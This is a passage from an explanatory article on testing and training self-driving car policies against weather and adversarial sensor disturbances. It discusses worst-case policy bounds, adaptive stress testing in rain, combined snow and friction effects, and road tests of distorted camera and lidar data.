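| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An *optimal* policy usually means one that does at least as well as every other policy in every state. Here it would have to score 1 in both states, because "always drive on" scores 1 in the first and "always brake" scores 1 in the second. No policy can do this. If the car brakes with probability x after a "clear" reading and y after a "person" reading, the adversary can reduce its score to 1 - max(x, y) in the first state and min(x, y) in the second, and these add up to at most 1.

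Zhang and colleagues prove that this can happen with *stationary Markovian* policies, which follow the same rule at all times and use only the latest observation. They also prove that choosing at random can beat every fixed rule, as the coin does here. Neither problem arises in an ordinary Markov decision process.

A developer can still find a good policy by deciding how much each state matters and choosing the best policy for that weighting. The theorem doesn't cover policies with memory, which can treat a reading that the lane is clear as suspect if the car detected a person half a second ago.

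A further theorem limits the damage an adversary can do:

largest loss ≤ α × largest difference between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ)

Here ŝ is any state in B(s), and the difference is the *total variation distance*, which runs from 0 for identical action probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 - γ)²] times the largest possible reward, where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. A policy can lose only a little reward if it behaves almost identically in states it could confuse.

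The bound is a weak guarantee. With a γ of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but the loss can't exceed 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the action probabilities differ by less than about 1%. In practice, it serves as a training penalty on policies whose actions change sharply when the observation changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues tested this penalty in ten environments, ranging from Atari games to simulated control tasks but not including road driving, and report much better resistance to attacks.

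### Natural and deliberate disturbance

Worst-case training treats both fog and a painted-over stop sign as if an opponent had chosen them. Someone who paints over a sign can choose the marks that do the most harm, but fog is not aimed at anything, and most of what it hides is irrelevant to the car's next decision.

The case for training against the worst disturbance in a set is that nobody knows the probability of most rare disturbances, and a large fleet will eventually meet rare and severe ones. A policy that copes with the worst disturbance in the set also copes with every milder one. This training may not reduce performance under normal conditions, since Zhang and colleagues found that their penalty improved performance in several of their environments even without an adversary.

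The objection to worst-case training is that it makes vehicles safer but too cautious. In the table above, tossing a coin is a sensible defence against an opponent, but when errors are random it scores only 0.5, while trusting the reading scores 0.99. Only braking all the time always protects the person, and this is the freezing robot problem again.

Fog can hide a pedestrian 80 metres away, but it rarely hides one at 5 metres. If the set B(s) lets the adversary erase a pedestrian at 5 metres, the car will crawl on a clear day. Researchers commonly let each pixel change by a few brightness levels. This limit models weather poorly because it permits intricate patterns that no weather produces and excludes real fog, which raised the brightness of a dark coat from 20 to 160 in the earlier example.

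Low friction needs a different adversary, because ice changes the dynamics T rather than O. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the adversary chooses T from a permitted set. The snow lane-keeping study used a third kind of adversary, which interfered with the car's steering and throttle commands.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Engineers first applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars. The method uses reinforcement learning to control the disturbances rather than the car.

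Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to lidar perception in rain. At each step, the learner picks an action a, which sets the random disturbance, and receives a reward:

- 0 if the system under test has failed
- log p(a) if it hasn't failed and the scene continues, where p(a) is the probability of that disturbance
- a large penalty if the scene ends without a failure

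Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely route to failure has the highest total. Suppose one route consists of three disturbances, each with a probability of 0.1, and another consists of one disturbance with a probability of 0.01 between two ordinary steps, each with a probability of 0.9. The totals are -6.9 and -4.8, so the learner selects the route with the single rare disturbance.

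The researchers added rain to 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long, using a physics-based program that removes some lidar points, shifts others and creates false reflections. They tested a system made up of a detector, a tracker and a predictor. A tracking failure meant losing a vehicle or misplacing it by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure meant that all five of the predictor's most confident paths ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. The table gives the share of scenes in which each search found a failure.

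| Search | Rain of 20–40 mm/h | Rain of 5–15 mm/h | Rain of 5–15 mm/h, prediction failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 51.2% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| Random search | 25.1% | 22.1% | 21.9% |

An attack that deletes the points a detector relies on most caused tracking failures in 69.1% of scenes, more than the stress test did, but rain is unlikely to remove exactly those points. In a separate demonstration on one turning car, the attack deleted 112 points and the stress test only 15, all at a single moment. Losing those 15 points turned the car's estimated heading by almost 180 degrees, and the software predicted the car would drive in the opposite direction.

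In one case of simulated rain, a vehicle in the next lane pulled away straight ahead, but the distorted points made it appear to turn across the autonomous car's path. This error could subject passengers to needless hard braking.

These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, so they don't mean that rain causes a failure in half of all scenes. Which failures count as likely also depends on the disturbance model, in which Delecki and colleagues assume that disturbances at successive steps are independent. A film of water that weakens the same part of the point cloud for ten steps then counts as ten unlikely events instead of one. The search could therefore rank a common, persistent fault below a rare, momentary one.

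### Distortions that occur together

A snowstorm puts false points in the lidar data, hides lane markings and reduces grip. It also makes pedestrians pull up their hoods, hurry, and step into the road where nobody has cleared the pavement. Testing each effect separately can completely miss the danger they create together.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h takes 0.5 seconds to react to a person in its lane. It detects the person at 60 metres in clear air, but at 40 metres in falling snow.

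| Condition | Detects her at | Needs to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling snow, dry road (μ = 0.8) | 40 m | 19 m | Stops in time |
| Clear air, packed snow (μ = 0.2) | 60 m | 56 m | Stops in time |
| Both | 40 m | 56 m | Hits her at about 29 km/h |

The car passes both separate tests and fails the combined one.

Testing poor visibility and slippery roads separately also leads developers to underestimate how often they occur together, because the same storms cause both. Suppose visibility is poor 1% of the time and the road is slippery 2% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 0.02%, but if the road is slippery during half of the periods of poor visibility, the true figure is 0.5%, or 25 times as high. A simulator can reproduce this link by sampling the weather first and then choosing visibility, friction and pedestrian behaviour to match.

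Vassilev and colleagues tested combinations of visual conditions in their stop-sign study. The first set used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and four degrees of obstruction, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. For one of the five detectors, predictions disagreed most when dense fog was combined with darkness.

The individual examples are weaker evidence that the effects compound. With a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign in clear weather, the mean probability passed the required 0.75 at about 13.5 metres. Adding heavy rain by day, or cloud, rain, fog and darkness together, delayed this to between 11 and 12 metres. At 30 mph the difference is less than a fifth of a second, so the ambulance caused most of the delay.

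The contrast was larger for a deliberately altered sign: at the stopping distance, the mean probability was about 0.40 in clear weather and 0.02 in dense fog with a low sun. The examples don't include an unaltered sign in the same fog, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from combining the alteration with the weather.

The study also used the dry-road stopping distance even in rain, so it left out the interaction in the table above. Including friction and pedestrian behaviour at three levels each would have raised the number of scenarios from 972 to 8,748. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this rapid growth and suggest random sampling or a guided search. Adaptive stress testing could perform the guided search.

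### From the simulator to the road

Simulated weather can differ from real weather in important ways. Vassilev and colleagues note that the CARLA simulator simplifies weather effects and that its cameras produce sharp images at speeds where real cameras would blur. One of their tests, described as severe sun glare, placed the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, where a real sun could not shine into the lens.

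They also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person standing in front of it. At 10 mph (16 km/h), the mean probability fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres, then recovered. At 25 mph (40 km/h), it stayed near zero until the car was too close to stop comfortably. Both patterns resemble the simulated ones, but two runs without bad weather can't validate simulated fog or rain.

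Lambertenghi and colleagues carried out a much larger road test, with 72 artificial distortions: 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar. They first applied the distortions to recorded data, then ran them on the car's computers to check how fast they ran, and finally applied them to live sensor data from a moving Volkswagen Passat. The study did not use a simulator, so it measures how well results from recordings carry over to the road but does not directly test whether results from simulation do.

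The car drove at 20 km/h past parked vehicles, on routes within a 450-metre stretch of public street that had no lane markings. One driving system was a small end-to-end network that steered from camera images. The other was a modular system that grouped lidar points into obstacles and planned a path around them. The researchers started each distortion at its highest severity and reduced the severity after a failure.

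The table gives some of the camera results. The error is the mean squared difference in steering angle between the altered and original recordings, in radians squared, averaged over all severities.

| Distortion | Error on recordings | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Finished only at the lowest severity |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Turned too little at the three highest severities |
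| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished at the highest severity |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Turned too sharply at the three highest severities |
| Snow | 0.21 | Finished at the highest severity |
| Gaussian pixel noise | 0.10 | Finished at the highest severity |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision near the end at the highest severity |

Pixel noise and the high-pass filter produced the same error but different outcomes. Two imitations of snow also led to different outcomes. The car also finished the street under the strongest impulse and speckle noise, two other kinds of random pixel error, so passing a noise test is weak evidence that a car can handle glare.

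Across all camera tests, the rank correlation between the error on recordings and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the five worst cases on the recordings was among the five worst on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, and two of the five worst cases matched.

The lidar results suggest why the agreement is so loose. The software kept 91% of its detections on average under a simple imitation of rain, yet the car failed at every severity. It kept only 74% under one form of random thinning, and the car always finished. During the drives, parked vehicles briefly vanished from the software's list and reappeared, which an average detection rate does not show. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that these gaps prevented the planner from settling on a path.

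Some of the flicker may come from how the weather is simulated. The simplified weather models keep a lidar point at distance d with probability exp(-αd), where α sets the severity, using an independent random draw for each point. They therefore capture how fog's effect varies with distance but not how it persists over time. The road test left out some of the most realistic weather models because they were too slow. Two physics-based snow models took more than 20 seconds per point cloud, against a limit of 200 milliseconds, and the camera fog model took 288 milliseconds per image, against a limit of 33.

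### Training on distorted images

The same researchers also tested whether training on distorted images helps in real conditions. They added one copy of each image, altered by a random distortion at a random severity, to the camera network's training data and continued training the network. They then tested the original and retrained networks on three drives each along the full street in each condition.

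| Real condition | Original network finished | Retrained network finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In difficult conditions, the retrained network finished all 12 runs, while the original finished only one. This is rare direct evidence that training with artificial distortions, even mostly crude ones, can improve driving on a real road. The retrained network also kept closer to the reference path in normal conditions, so it did not show the caution that critics expect from worst-case training. However, the researchers drew distortions at random and did not search for the worst ones.

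After twelve successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers tested both networks on the same street where the networks had learned to drive, and the original was so fragile that it failed on a wet road. A commercial system trained on millions of varied miles would probably gain less. The tests included no ice or crossing pedestrians, so they concern O almost entirely.

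### Generated weather

Video generators could supply far more realistic distortions. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang et al., 2026) starts from real bad-weather videos and uses other models to make an artificial clear version of each, because nobody can film the same drive in both sunshine and a snowstorm. Its generator learns to turn the clear version back into the original, so the training target is always real weather. *RealWeather* then uses the generator's output to train the reverse conversion, from bad weather to clear, which produces more realistic clear videos for further training.

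The results include tyre spray, reflections on wet roads and sweeping windscreen wipers, which simple filters leave out. To stop the generator from inventing or moving objects, the researchers reward it for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place. They measure this by dividing the overlap between the old and new outlines by the total area they cover. This training raised the average from 0.54 to 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. The outlines still differ enough that some of the original labels could be wrong.

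A drawback of keeping everything in place is that pedestrians in a generated snowstorm walk as they did in the sun, and other cars brake as they did on dry asphalt. The method therefore changes O but not T. Ning and colleagues score their videos for realism and for how well they preserve the scene, but not for their effect on a detector or a driving policy. In *AutoAWG*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that a similar generator is useful in practice for perception, but better perception on recordings is only loosely related to better driving, as the Passat tests showed.

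*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a generator that goes beyond simulating weather on recorded streets. It produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes such as a tornado, light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. According to the trade site Martechvibe, engineers can also change the car's actions and the behaviour of surrounding vehicles, so the model could in principle alter T as well as O. That would help only if generated cars slide on ice as real ones do, and the announcement gave no benchmark comparisons or independent validation data.

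There appears to be no public evidence, then, that training on generated rare weather improves driving on real roads. Using the Passat experiment as a template, researchers could test this by training two copies of a policy, one with generated snow and one without, and driving both on the same snowy roads with measured friction.
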